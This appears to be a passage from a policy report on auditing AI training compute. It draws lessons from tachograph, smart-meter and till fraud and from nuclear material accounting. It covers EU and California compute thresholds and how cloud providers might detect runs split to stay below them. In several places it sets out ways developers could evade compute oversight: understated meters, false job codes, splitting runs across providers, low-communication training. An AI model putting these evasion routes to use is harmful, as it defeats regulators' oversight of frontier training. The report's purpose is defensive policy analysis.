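Inspectors need training and equipment to do this. Between the two reporting periods, the number of officers in the EU trained to analyse digital tachographs fell from 20,058 to 17,081, and the number of devices for reading them fell from 13,031 to 8,336.

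#### The second-generation tachograph

The EU has responded by building an independent check on movement into the tachograph. Since June 2019, new lorries have had to carry smart tachographs, which contain a satellite receiver and compare the movement it detects with the signals from the gearbox. A second version became compulsory in new lorries in August 2023. According to the telecoms company A1 Digital, it also records border crossings and loading, and checks that the satellite signals are genuine. But the European Commission says that Galileo, the EU's satellite system, was still testing the service that authenticates its signals when the rule took effect.

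Inspectors can also read certain data by radio. According to trans.info, the second version transmits 25 items, six more than the first, including errors that suggest tampering and whether the driver is over the limit. The law allows inspectors to use this data only to decide which lorries to stop.

It is too early to say how much this has reduced fraud, because only 2% of the tachographs checked in 2021 and 2022 were smart, and all of those were the first version. 12% were still analogue, 16 years after digital tachographs became compulsory in new lorries. The EU eventually set deadlines for replacing older devices in lorries that cross borders. The European Commission's *TRACE II Tachograph Enforcement Guidance* (2023) gives the deadlines as the end of 2024 for analogue and first-generation digital tachographs and August 2025 for the first smart version.

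### Smart electricity meters

A smart meter measures a customer's electricity use and sends the readings to the utility, so nobody has to visit to read it. This saves money, but it also ends the regular visits when someone might notice damage.

#### Puerto Rico

In 2009 a utility in Puerto Rico asked the FBI to investigate electricity thefts that it linked to its new smart meters. Krebs on Security (2012) published details from the FBI's confidential bulletin. The bureau believed that former employees of the utility and of the meter's manufacturer were altering meters for money. They charged $300 to $1,000 for a household meter and about $3,000 for a commercial one, according to Greentech Media's *FBI Finds Smart Meter Hacking Surprisingly Easy*. The weakness was in the credentials that protect a meter's settings.

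The altered meters kept sending readings, so they appeared to work normally. Security Magazine quotes the bulletin as saying they typically cut a customer's bill by 50% to 75%. To find out how common they were, the utility inspected a sample of meters in the field and found that about 10% had been altered.

The best-known figure from the case, the FBI's estimate that losses "could reach" $400 million a year, looks high. The island's main utility has nearly 1.5 million meters, according to FEMA (2023), the US disaster agency. If 10% of them were altered, the utility would have to lose an average of about $2,700 a year on each to reach that total. At the stated discounts, the correct bills for those meters would average between $3,600 and $5,300 a year, so large commercial customers would have to account for much of the loss.

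FEMA has since allocated over $786 million to replace the meters, citing hurricane damage, so the replacement is not evidence of a redesign against fraud.

#### Malta

In February 2014 Malta's energy minister announced that an internal investigation at Enemalta, the national utility, had uncovered about 1,000 smart meters set to record too little electricity. The country was then installing 250,000 smart meters. MaltaToday's *Police set to arraign account holders over electricity theft* reports that the meters' supplier could at first find nothing wrong with them.

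Estimated and proven losses again differ widely. The minister put all electricity theft in Malta at 10% of consumption, or around €30 million a year (The Malta Independent, *Government busts smart meter tampering racket*, 2014). A few days later, The Malta Independent (2014) gave the same sum as the cost of the meter fraud alone. That would be €30,000 a year for each of the 1,000 meters, which is hard to believe because many were in homes.

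The courts dealt with much smaller amounts. According to MaltaToday's *Second Enemalta employee admits involvement in smart meter tampering*, one Enemalta employee admitted altering 250 meters and went to prison for two years, and another admitted altering about ten and defrauding the company of about €3,000. The government offered customers an amnesty if they confessed and paid. Prosecutors charged 14 customers who had not with stealing €93,000 between them, according to MaltaToday's *Fourteen Enemalta clients charged with stealing €93,000 in electricity*. If those 14 were typical, 1,000 meters would account for about €6.6 million.

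Finding an altered meter doesn't prove who arranged the tampering. Enemalta's former head of accounts was convicted after investigators found an altered meter in his home, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because the evidence didn't support a safe conviction, according to MaltaToday's *Former Enemalta accounts chief acquitted of metre tampering as court overturns conviction*.

Despite these cases, smart meters may still reduce theft overall. Greentech Media expects a large reduction for most utilities, because fewer people know how to alter a digital meter. Those who do know are often the people who built or serviced it.

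### Cash registers

A cash register records sales, and tax offices use the records to check how much a business owes. Some owners install software that deletes or changes records of sales after the customer has paid. The OECD's *Electronic Sales Suppression* (2013) describes how auditors can detect this and cites an estimate that Canadian restaurants alone could be suppressing $2.4 billion in a year. This figure appears to be the value of the hidden sales, so the lost tax would be much smaller.

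Several governments have since required tills that protect their records. According to the OECD (2017), Quebec recovered about €822 million in taxes after introducing the technology in restaurants. VAT revenue rose by 15% in the Hungarian sectors that had to use new tills, and VAT collected on sales rose by 20% in Rwanda. Growth or stricter inspections could explain part of these increases, but similar results in three very different economies suggest that a protected recorder can bring in substantial revenue even when it doesn't stop every kind of fraud.

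#### Germany's security module

Germany's system is the closest to the log proposed for AI chips. Since 2020, electronic tills have had to contain a certified security module that numbers and signs each transaction, so any later change leaves a trace. The business must also give every customer a receipt and be able to export its records in a standard format. KPMG (2026) notes that violations can bring fines of up to €25,000, and that the tax office may add its own estimate of missing sales to the tax bill.

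The law requires certification because a sound design can still be implemented badly. BSI, Germany's information-security agency, told lawmakers that attacks usually exploit faults in implementation, and that only independent testing against a standard would show how secure a module was.

The module can sign only what someone enters in the till. *Zu den neuen Vorgaben des BSI bei der Kassendatenfiskalisierung*, an article in a German business-law journal, cites a 2021 risk analysis in which an IT security association found that sales never entered could cause by far the most damage. BSI had already acknowledged in 2020 that technology could not prevent this. The receipt rule helps because a customer may notice a missing receipt, but a customer who doesn't care won't report it. Based on expert judgement rather than measurements of fraud, the association considered most other risks largely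 under control, provided the module ran in the cloud.

Tax offices therefore also observe sales in person. Thuringia's finance ministry (Thüringer Finanzministerium, 2023) says that an unannounced check usually starts with test purchases and quiet observation. The inspector then knows that the test purchases should appear in the log.

On-site checks of cash registers are rare. The Sächsischer Rechnungshof's *Kassennachschau*, a 2023 report by Saxony's court of audit, found that the state's tax offices carried out at most 344 a year, for more than 57,000 businesses that warranted them. At that rate, each business could expect a visit about once every 166 years. The auditors concluded that the tax offices could not supervise the use of compliant tills in this way.

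For years the tax offices didn't have a complete list of tills either. Businesses had until the end of July 2025 to report their existing tills, with serial numbers, according to a till seller's *Information zum Meldeverfahren für Olympia Kassen*. That deadline came more than five years after the modules became compulsory.

### Where the recorders failed

The cases fall into four groups according to where the record went wrong:

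| Point of failure | Example | What exposed it | Counterpart in chip metering |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sensor, before the log | A tachograph that shows rest while the lorry is moving | Police observation, tracking data | The path from a chip's counter to the circuit that signs its readings |
| The device | A till whose software changes past sales | Tax audits | The chip's firmware and stored log |
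| People with service credentials | Utility staff in Malta; former utility and manufacturer staff in Puerto Rico | Physical tests of meters | Staff who can sign firmware, replace a meter or register a chip as scrapped |
| Transactions never entered | Sales that bypass the till | Test purchases | Chips that never report |

A fraud can involve both insiders and false measurement. In Malta, insiders provided the access, but the readings were already false when the meter measured the current, so better signatures on the stored readings would not have helped.

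Signatures and hash chains mainly protect the device. The German experience suggests that once they work, the largest remaining risk is transactions that never reach it. Tachograph figures also suggest this. Missing or deficient records of driving time made up 27% of all offences in 2021 and 2022, while offences involving the recording equipment made up 12%, although carelessness probably explains many of the missing records.

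Driving on someone else's card is a tachograph fraud that fits none of the rows well. The sensor and the device both work correctly, but the hours appear under the wrong name. DVSA's *Drivers hours staying on track* (2016) warns drivers against it, and describes a man who lost his licence to drive lorries after 84 offences, including false records. The equivalent for AI chips would be a genuine count of operations with a false job code, which would make part of a large run look like a different run.

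### What carries over to AI chips

The most useful lesson is to compare the log with data that someone else collected for another purpose. Insurance trackers and test purchases revealed fraud that the official recorders could not, without better recorders being needed. For AI chips, the nearest equivalents are cloud invoices and electricity meters.

How well a second source can expose a false record depends on how far the record is from the truth. A lorry is either moving or not, so a single observation can expose a false tachograph record. A chip meter that reported half the true number of operations would be more like an altered smart meter in Puerto Rico, which kept sending believable readings. The second source would have to be accurate enough to distinguish half the operations from all of them. Energy readings might be accurate enough for an entire run whose number format is known, but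 probably not to detect an understatement of 10%.

German tax offices can estimate the sales a business failed to record, which makes deleting records less attractive. This supports treating a chip as if it ran at full speed during any hours missing from its log.

Service access needs its own controls. A metering system could require two people from different organisations to approve each repair or firmware change, and log each approval. Certification alone would not be enough, since the people who altered meters in Malta and Puerto Rico had learned about them through their jobs.

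#### Fewer owners

Europe's inspectors deal with millions of lorries, and Saxony's with tens of thousands of shops. Only a few operators own enough chips for a run of 10^26 FLOP, so a regulator could inspect each of their sites several times a year, making inspection far more likely than it is for a shop in Saxony. An AI chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, whereas Malta's whole smart-grid programme cost about €280 per meter, so chip makers could afford much better protection.

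Having few owners makes sampling less useful, however. A utility can estimate how common fraud is by checking a sample of its meters, and it can tolerate missing some. An inspectorate that oversees 20 operators has too few to estimate a rate of cheating, and if it misses one cheater, it might miss the only run that mattered.

#### Higher stakes and state backing

Most of the cheats in these cases had little money and could gain little. British courts imposed an average fine of £756 for tachograph and record offences between April and June 2025, according to the government's *Top heavy goods vehicle (HGV) offences for prosecution* (2025). At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the example run of 70 million chip-hours would cost $140 million. A developer with that much at stake could hire specialists to attack a meter, and a fine on the German scale would not deter it. Fraud rates for tills and lorries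 therefore tell us little about how often or how skilfully AI developers would cheat.

State backing for fraud would remove protections that these systems depend on. In Malta, the utility was losing money and wanted to find the altered meters, and it could call the police. A government that wanted to conceal a training run could order the technicians to cooperate and then refuse to investigate them. Enforcement can be weak even between friendly countries. Five years after the start of an EU system for pursuing foreign tachograph offenders, the BBC's *Rise in lorry tachograph tampering on UK roads* found no evidence that authorities had ever used their powers under it.

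## Adding up the chips and checking the declared figure

An auditor with a complete set of genuine logs still has to turn them into one number to compare with the developer's declaration. The invented Slurm job with 16,384 H100s shows why this takes more than a sum. Suppose that, after two attempts at the job, the developer finished training the model with a second provider:

| Job | Chips | Hours | Chip-hours | FLOP at 40% utilisation |
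|---|---|---|---|---|
| First provider, first attempt | 16,384 | 196 | 3,211,264 | 4.6 × 10^24 |
| First provider, second attempt | 16,384 | 294 | 4,816,896 | 6.9 × 10^24 |
| Second provider | 8,192 | 400 | 3,276,800 | 4.7 × 10^24 |
| Whole run | | | 11,304,960 | 1.6 × 10^25 |

None of the three jobs reaches the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but the run exceeds it by 60%.

### From records to one run

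The auditor could work through the records in six steps:

1. Remove duplicates. The same record may arrive from a chip's log and from a backup, so the auditor keeps one copy for each chip identifier and sequence number. Two records with the same number but different contents are a sign of tampering.
2. Align the clocks. When two chips have both recorded the same transfer, the difference between their times shows how far apart their clocks are.
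3. Assign chip-hours to jobs. If a chip changed jobs in the middle of an hour, the auditor divides that hour's record between them. Hours that match no job stay on a separate list.
4. Join jobs into runs, across restarts and sites.
5. Convert the result to FLOP, using the chips' counts of operations if they have trustworthy ones, and otherwise chip-hours, peak speed and utilisation.
6. Attach an uncertainty.

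Invoices and scheduler entries cover the same hours as the chips' logs, so the auditor should check them against the logs rather than add them to the total. Counting the second provider's job twice, once from the provider's records and once from the developer's, would raise the total to 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

Small clock errors hardly matter. A clock that runs fast by 20 parts per million gains only 50 seconds in 29 days. A wrong time zone could assign an hour of work by 16,384 chips to the wrong job, but that is only 0.3% of the second attempt.

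Working out which jobs belong to the same training run is harder. Network records can link chips that exchanged data, but the developer may have carried the weights to the second provider on a drive. The saved weights are better evidence. A job that continues earlier training starts from a saved copy of the weights and ends by saving another. If the hash of the second provider's starting copy matches the hash of the first provider's final copy, the jobs belong to the same run. The auditor would therefore need the hashes of the starting and final copies for every large job.

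Developers may also train two models from the same saved copy. Each model's total then includes the training done before that copy was saved, so the totals for all models can add up to more computation than the chips performed. An auditor accounting for a whole data centre has to count that shared training only once.

### Which errors shrink

Suppose that 100,000 chips each do the same amount of work, *x*, and that each meter is typically wrong by 10% of *x*, in either direction and independently of the others. Some readings are too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancel. For independent errors, it is the squares that add up:

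typical error of the sum = √(100,000 × (0.1x)²) = 0.1x × √100,000 ≈ 31.6x

The sum is 100,000*x*, so the relative error is 31.6 ÷ 100,000, or about 0.03%. If every meter also reads 5% low because the manufacturer calibrated them all against the same faulty standard, these errors don't cancel, and the total is 5% low. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, the independent errors amount to about 3 × 10^22 FLOP and the shared error to 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

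Most real errors fall between these cases. If the correlation between the meters' 10% errors is just 0.01, the error in the total is about 1% instead of 0.03%, and adding more chips doesn't reduce it. Chips of the same type, production batch or firmware version can also share errors.

| Source of error | Effect on the total for 100,000 chips |
|---|---|
| Independent 10% errors in each chip's reading | 0.03% either way |
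| 10% errors that all chips in a batch share, with 20 equal batches | 2.2% either way |
| A 5% calibration error in every chip | 5% |
| 3,000 chips missing from the records | 3% too low |
| Assuming 40% utilisation when it was 35% | 14% too high |
| Converting busy time at the 16-bit speed when half the operations used 8-bit numbers | 25% too low |

More precise meters would therefore be a poor use of money. Reducing the independent error from 10% to 1% would reduce the error in the total by a few hundredths of a percent. The auditor should instead find out which number formats the run used, measure utilisation, and check the list of chips.

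Calibration is also worthwhile, and it requires testing only a sample of chips. If the auditor runs a job of known size on 400 randomly chosen chips, their average error will give the shared error to within about 0.5% (10% ÷ √400). The job has to resemble real training, and the auditor should test each type of chip and firmware separately.

The cancellation also depends on nobody manipulating the readings. An operator who lowers every reading by 5% creates a shared error, and a larger fleet doesn't make it easier to detect.

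### How developers calculate the figure in Europe

The declared figure is also uncertain. The European Commission (2025) explains how to calculate the figure in its guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models. The guidelines don't bind providers, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them.

A provider has to estimate a model's training compute before the main training run starts. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, give the amount to two significant figures and describe how it arrived at that amount. If the estimate is lower, the provider has to track the actual total during training and for the rest of the model's life. The figure in a notification may therefore be a forecast, and an auditor would need an updated figure to compare with the logs.

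Providers can choose between two methods. The hardware-based method uses the machine formula. If the number of chips changes, the provider calculates each period separately and adds the results. The architecture-based method counts the operations the model's design requires. For large dense language models, the Commission accepts six operations per parameter per token.

Either way, the estimate must be accurate to within 30% in the provider's best judgement, and the provider must document its assumptions. The margin is a share of the reported figure, so a reported 8 × 10^24 FLOP allows for a true total of up to 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP. The annex on calculating compute does not specify what happens when an estimate is below the threshold but its margin extends above it.

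The Commission settles two of the questions in designing a meter. All operations count equally, whatever their number format, and providers can leave out the recomputation of activations. The count for the invented run with a trillion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would therefore start from 0.90 × 10^26 FLOP, although its chips executed 1.31 × 10^26.

#### Weak points in the two methods

The hardware-based method requires a figure for "GPU utilisation". NVIDIA uses the same name for a reading that can show 100% on a nearly idle chip, so a developer who used that reading could overstate their compute several times over. The correct input is model FLOP utilisation (MFU).

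One of the Commission's examples shows how misleading an assumed utilisation rate can be. A model with a billion parameters was trained for 370,000 H100-hours. The Commission assumes 50% utilisation, which gives 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. For the other method to give the same answer, the model would have needed about 110 trillion training tokens, three times as many as in any other example in the annex. With 36 trillion, the most in those other examples, utilisation would have been only about 16%. Utilisation may have been much lower than the Commission assumed, or the hours may have included work other than training.

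The architecture-based method undercounts the arithmetic for long texts because its formula leaves out the work a transformer does to compare each token with the earlier ones. According to a footnote in the guidelines, the formula is safe if the model has far more parameters than one-twelfth of the number of tokens it reads at once, which is true of almost any language model. However, the 2020 paper on scaling laws that the Commission cites applies the condition to the model's width, which is how many numbers represent each token inside it. For a model with a width of 16,384, the comparisons add about 4% to the arithmetic when it trains on texts of 8,192 tokens, and about two-thirds when the texts have 131,072.

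*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, compared the two methods on 23 models and found that their results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. With a gap of that size, if the higher estimate is right, the lower one falls outside the 30% margin. The study recommends that developers report both figures and that regulators use their geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. For the average gap, the geometric mean is within a factor of about 1.18 of each estimate.

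Reporting both figures would help an auditor spot mistakes, but averaging them doesn't make them more accurate, because if one is right and the other is wrong, the mean is wrong too. The two may also be less independent than they look. Developers often calculate utilisation by multiplying tokens processed per second by six times the number of parameters, then dividing by the chips' peak speed. If a developer puts that value into the machine formula, the two methods agree automatically. Comparing them can reveal errors only if utilisation is measured another way, such as with protected counters that record how busy the tensor cores were.

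### California's definition

California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The law covers a developer once it starts a run that it intends to take past the threshold.

The definition has no list of exclusions, no permitted margin and no method of calculation. It doesn't specify whether recomputed activations count. In the run with 15 trillion tokens, including them raises the total from 0.90 × 10^26 to 1.20 × 10^26 FLOP, crossing the Californian threshold. A developer could defend either figure, so an auditor should ask which operations the declared figure covers before judging whether it's correct.

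Counting integer operations too closes a possible gap, because some chips can multiply whole numbers more efficiently than floating-point ones. The European threshold refers only to floating-point operations.

### Items that can move a run across a threshold

The Commission's general rule is that all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities counts. It also lists exceptions, and these can decide whether a model crosses the threshold. Suppose that a developer spends 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP on the main training run. The table adds one other item at a time:

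| Item | Extra FLOP | New total | European guidelines | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A failed run, abandoned after a fifth of the training | 1.7 × 10^24 | 1.02 × 10^25 | Probably excluded if the developer discards the weights | Not mentioned |
| Small experiments to find better methods | 2.0 × 10^24 | 1.05 × 10^25 | Excluded | Not mentioned |
| Generating private synthetic data | 3.2 × 10^24 | 1.17 × 10^25 | Included | Not mentioned |
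| Training the parent model for distillation | 5.0 × 10^25 | 5.85 × 10^25 | Excluded | Not mentioned |
| Reinforcement learning | 2.1 × 10^24 | 1.06 × 10^25 | Included, except for training reward models | Included |
| Three later rounds of fine-tuning by the developer | 1.8 × 10^24 | 1.03 × 10^25 | Included | Included |

Each item alone would take the model past 10^25 FLOP, if it counted.

The Commission excludes experiments because they contribute only what people learn from them. Erben and colleagues also leave out abandoned branches of training, which they compare to the general progress of the field. Leaving these out is reasonable for measuring a model, but it makes auditing harder, because the chips' meters record a failed run like any other and the developer has to show that nothing from it went into the final model. If a later job started from the failed run's saved weights, the exclusion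 no longer applies. Neither the guidelines' annex nor SB 53 mentions steps that the chips repeat after a hardware fault.

#### Synthetic data and distillation

Synthetic data is text or other material that a model has generated for use in training. In the example, a model with 400 billion parameters writes four trillion tokens, at two operations per parameter per token, and the developer keeps only a tenth of them. Under the Commission's rule, the compute used to generate the discarded tokens also counts, because the developer had to generate them to select the rest. If only the kept tokens counted, synthetic data would add 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP and the trained model would stay below the threshold.

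Synthetic data that anyone can access doesn't count toward a model's total, since developers may be unable to tell it from other public data. The same text can therefore count or not, depending on whether its creator published it. Erben and colleagues would have excluded all reusable synthetic data, partly because auditors would find it hard to detect in a dataset. They acknowledge, however, that the AI Act lists generating such data among the activities that count.

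Distillation means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one, its parent. The Commission doesn't count the computation that went into training the parent, so the smaller model may have abilities that took far more computation to produce than its declared total suggests. Erben and colleagues explain that the parent's computation is hard to count because nobody can say how much of it corresponds to a given improvement in the smaller model.

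#### Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning

In reinforcement learning, generating the practice material can take far more computation than learning from it. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that taught itself the game of Go, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each move during practice and 10^11 FLOP to learn from it, according to Erben and colleagues. A rule that counted only the computation used to adjust the model would have missed more than 99% of the total.

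The reinforcement learning in the table is 20% of the total, the estimate Erben and colleagues cite for all the later training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from January 2025. They note that they would not have predicted such a large share a year earlier. They also propose letting developers omit minor techniques from their detailed records if these add up to less than 20% of the total. In the example, an omission just under that limit would still be enough to hide the crossing.

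Other techniques use too little compute to matter for the total. Erben and colleagues estimate that one method of teaching a 405-billion-parameter model to give preferred answers took 5 × 10^20 FLOP, about a hundred-thousandth of the compute used in the original training. The method raised the model's average score on a set of tests from 58.2 to 61.2.

Later fine-tuning can push a model over the threshold a year after its release, because the Commission treats everything the provider does to a model after the main run as part of the same model. An auditor would have to keep updating the total for as long as the developer keeps training the model.

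### Reconciling a published case

Few developers have published the chip-hours, parameters and tokens for a very large model. Meta did for Llama 3.1 405B, which it released in July 2024. It trained the dense, 405-billion-parameter model on 15.6 trillion tokens, mostly using 16,384 H100s. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and about 30.8 million H100-hours for training.

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion = 3.79 × 10^25 FLOP

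30.8 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s = 1.10 × 10^26 FLOP at peak speed

3.8 × 10^25 ÷ 1.10 × 10^26 ≈ 35% overall utilisation

The declared figure almost exactly matches the result of the model formula and was probably calculated from it, so only the chip-hours offer a separate check. That check is weak unless utilisation is known, because chips running at peak speed for those hours could have exceeded even California's threshold of 10^26.

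Meta reported that utilisation was 38–43% while training was running, depending on the number of chips and the length of the texts. At 41%, the declared computation needs 26.0 million chip-hours, which leaves 4.8 million to explain:

| Item | Million chip-hours | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Declared computation | 26.0 | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP at 41% utilisation |
| Interruptions | up to 3.1 | Meta said that more than 90% of the time went into effective training |
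| Comparisons between tokens | about 1.1 | The model formula omits them; they add about 4% for texts of 8,192 tokens |
| Fine-tuning | about 0.2 | Erben and colleagues estimate it at about 1% of the main run |
| Remainder | about 0.4 | Possibly repeated steps, tests or the final training on longer texts |
| Total | 30.8 | |

Interruptions cover the time chips spend waiting for repairs or repeating lost work. The comparisons between tokens belong in the table only if Meta included them when it calculated utilisation, and the fine-tuning hours belong there only if Meta's total covers that stage. Recomputed activations probably explain little of the difference, since Meta said it could train on texts of 8,192 tokens without recomputing them.

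The remainder is small partly by luck. The declared computation would need 28.1 million chip-hours at 38% utilisation and 24.8 million at 43%. The difference of 3.3 million chip-hours is eight times the remainder and, at 41% utilisation, would be enough for another 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about an eighth of the declared total. The published figures are therefore consistent with Meta's declaration, but an auditor couldn't use them to detect a moderately large extra job. To detect one, the auditor would need utilisation for each day of the run and a list of the interruptions.

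### Runs divided among providers

All of this assumes that the auditor has every provider's records. If a run is split across providers, each may see only a job too small to report. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) call deliberately splitting a run "compute structuring", after the practice of splitting payments to avoid bank reporting rules. They argue that cloud providers could detect it with records they mostly keep already.

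Seferis and Fist's method has two stages. In the first, each provider checks every job against three limits: the total operations it could have done, its speed in operations per second, and the speed of the connections between its machines. A job above all three limits counts as training, and a job above only one or two counts as potential training. The limit on total operations should be well below the legal threshold. For a threshold of 10^26, they suggest a limit of 10^24, so a developer would have to split a run that reached the threshold into at least a hundred jobs to keep each one below the limit.

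The second stage adds up each customer's potential training jobs if they follow one another, or if they run at the same time and exchange a lot of data. If the combined operations or speed exceed a limit, someone inspects the customer. The limit on speed is meant to catch a run early, and should be low enough that training a frontier model below it would take three to four years.

#### What the method depends on

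Seferis and Fist list five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten providers can support frontier training.
- Providers record the necessary measurements for each job.
- They verify who their customers are.
- They report large jobs to one another or to a central body.
- Developers want to finish a model within about 18 months.

The first assumption looks the most fragile. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large run, so inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centres. Heim and colleagues are more optimistic, arguing that a well-chosen threshold would force a customer to divide a run among more than ten providers, and that this number would rise as frontier runs grow. They think one provider could fairly easily recognise a run spread over its own data centres, but that combining data from several companies would be much harder.

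Providers also have to use the same identifier for the same customer, even if they replace legal names with codes, as Seferis and Fist suggest. Because the method adds up jobs by customer, the people using it would also need to know when separate companies have the same owner or are working on the same model. A useful report would contain the customer's code, its owners' codes, the start and end times, the type and number of chips, the amount of data sent outside, and the hashes of the starting and final weights. Developers with their own data centres would have to file the same reports, or the part of a run that they did in-house would be missing.

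Seferis and Fist think the main difficulty is political, because the United States, the European Union and China would need a common procedure. They think providers might start sharing records voluntarily before one exists.

#### How strong the argument is

Seferis and Fist support their method by reasoning through the possible cases. They didn't test it on real records, so they have no detection rate or false-alarm rate. Their strongest point is that disguising a job can add activity but can't remove the arithmetic that training needs, so a job that exceeds the limits will still exceed them when disguised.

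The same limits would apply to many ordinary customers. Completing 10^26 FLOP in three to four years takes about 800 to 1,100 H100s at peak speed, so a company that rents 1,100 H100s to serve a chatbot could be inspected. Seferis and Fist accept some unnecessary inspections because they expect few companies to be large enough to reach the limits. That expectation becomes less convincing as more companies rent thousands of chips. Better classification of workloads would reduce unnecessary inspections, and Rahman and Tajdari present their telemetry classifier as the tool that has been missing. They also warn that the defence fails if customers can disguise training well enough to fool their own provider.

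The method is weakest when the parts of a run hardly communicate. Seferis and Fist considered experiments that cut communication by a factor of about 500, using small models and at most four servers with eight chips each. They concluded that even a reduction of 1,000 times or more would leave a large and regular flow of data. The training of Covenant-72B has since cut communication by a factor of about 4,400.

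That reduction affects where to set the limit on data exchanged between jobs. Seferis and Fist would multiply the size of a frontier model by the number of updates, then set the limit a few orders of magnitude below the result. For a model with a trillion parameters and 334,000 training steps, the result is about 670,000 terabytes. With Covenant-72B's method, each copy of the model would send about 300 terabytes over the whole run, which is under a limit a thousand times below that result but over a limit ten thousand times below it. The limit therefore needs to be revised regularly as training methods change.

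Even the lower limit would fail if developers could train parts of a model separately, with almost no communication between them, and combine them at the end. Seferis and Fist say this is the one case their method can't handle, and suggest that it might require evidence from the hardware. Matching the hashes of saved weights would help too, because the final job has to load the parts that the earlier jobs produced.

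Inspecting chips at random offers some protection without relying on the reports. Shavit proves that, if snapshots of the weights are taken at random times, an owner can't lower the chance of detection by spreading a run over more of its chips for less time each. Each chip used is less likely to contain a snapshot, but an inspector is more likely to pick a chip that took part. The proof covers a run divided among providers only if inspectors treat all the providers' chips as one pool, as Shavit suggests.

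## Balancing a data centre's whole account, as nuclear inspectors do

An accurate total for a declared run doesn't show what the site's other chips were doing at the time, or what the same chips did before and after. Compute accounting is meant to show this too, by covering every available chip-hour. Nuclear inspectors similarly check civil plants to make sure no plutonium or uranium has gone missing. Their method has a well-understood weakness that a data centre's account would share.

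### How inspectors balance a plant

Plant operators keep the accounts, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, verify them. The operator divides a plant into material balance areas, which are zones where it can measure everything that enters or leaves. At intervals it also measures everything inside. Material unaccounted for (MUF) is the difference between what the books show and what is there:

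MUF = (opening inventory + receipts − shipments) − closing inventory

Receipts include any material the plant produces, and shipments include waste. Suppose a large plant for extracting plutonium from spent fuel starts the year with 400 kg, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,950 kg and ends with 430 kg. It should have 450 kg according to its books, so the MUF is 20 kg.

What that means depends on the type of plant. If the material comes in countable items, such as sealed fuel rods, the MUF should be zero, and any other result is a problem to investigate. A plant that handles liquids and powders has to weigh and sample them. As Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF* explains, its balance is never exactly zero, because every measurement contains some error. When the errors are independent, the standard error of MUF is:

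σ(MUF) = √(σ(opening)² + σ(receipts)² + σ(shipments)² + σ(closing)²)

The IAEA expects a standard error of about 1% for plutonium extraction, which is 80 kg on eight tonnes a year. Its "significant quantity" of plutonium, roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, is 8 kg. The missing 20 kg is two and a half significant quantities but only a quarter of a standard error, so the balance alone gives no good reason to suspect a loss.

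Inspectors usually set the alarm at two or three standard errors. If the errors follow a normal distribution and the test looks only for losses, the choice has these consequences:

| Alarm threshold | False alarms when nothing is missing | Chance of detecting a loss of 8 kg | Chance of detecting a loss of 80 kg | Loss detected 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 kg (1σ) | 16% | 18% | 50% | 212 kg |
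| 160 kg (2σ) | 2.3% | 2.9% | 16% | 292 kg |
| 240 kg (3σ) | 0.13% | 0.19% | 2.3% | 372 kg |

No threshold solves the problem. If the alarm is set at two standard errors, losing one significant quantity barely changes the chance of an alarm, and the test reliably detects only losses of at least 36 significant quantities.

Balancing the books more often makes sudden losses easier to detect. If the plant did so monthly and the error stayed at 1% of the month's throughput, the standard error would be 6.7 kg. With the alarm threshold set at two standard errors, the chance of detecting a sudden loss of 8 kg would rise to 21%. The same 8 kg lost gradually over the year would add less than 0.7 kg to each monthly balance, which is again a tenth of a standard error.

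### The leak at THORP

In 2005 this kind of accounting uncovered a real loss at THORP, a British plant that reprocessed spent nuclear fuel. It processed the fuel in batches called campaigns, and staff compared the material that had entered with the amount they could account for afterwards. This comparison, the "shipper/receiver difference", isn't MUF but works on the same principle. Modern Power Systems gives the percentages:

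| Date | Difference | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2004 | 0.59%, against a normal margin of ±0.45% | Staff were not concerned |
| March 2005 | 3% | An independent check confirmed it, but staff blamed the complexity of the campaign and work continued |
| 13 April 2005 | 3.9% | |
| 14 April 2005 | 9% | |
| 18 April 2005 | | Staff calculated that liquid had escaped during three campaigns, and the plant shut down |

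A pipe had cracked from fatigue. Video showed that it had broken completely just above a tank, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Culture clubbed*. About 83,000 litres of liquid lay on the floor of a sealed concrete cell. Engineering X's *Towards a simpler and safer nuclear sector* reports that the liquid contained 22 tonnes of uranium and 160 kg of plutonium (20 significant quantities), and that the leak had begun at least eight months earlier. Nobody had stolen anything. A court later fined the operator £500,000.

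The accounts were useful because they showed a discrepancy when the instrument that should have revealed the leak had failed. A level gauge in the cell had stuck, and when staff reset it, the reading jumped from 0.2 to 1.8 metres, according to Nuclear Engineering International. But the accounting was slow, and staff explained away a confirmed discrepancy more than six times the normal margin. The US Department of Energy lists other signs that operators missed, including uranium in samples from the cell's drain. Chip auditors should therefore decide in advance which discrepancies require an investigation, even when the operator has a plausible explanation.

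### The same balance for chips

The chips at a data centre are countable items. If a site starts the month with 100,000, receives 4,000 and removes 1,500, it should have exactly 102,500 at the end. If an inspector finds 102,490, measurement error can't explain the missing ten.

The number of chips and the time they were on site give the available chip-hours, and the balance is:

unexplained chip-hours = available chip-hours − explained chip-hours

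For the example cluster of 100,000 H100s, an invented account for 30 days might be:

| Entry | Million chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Available (100,000 × 720 hours) | 72.0 |
| Declared training run | 34.0 |
| Serving users | 22.0 |
| Experiments | 9.0 |
| Repairs and failures | 2.5 |
| Idle | 3.8 |
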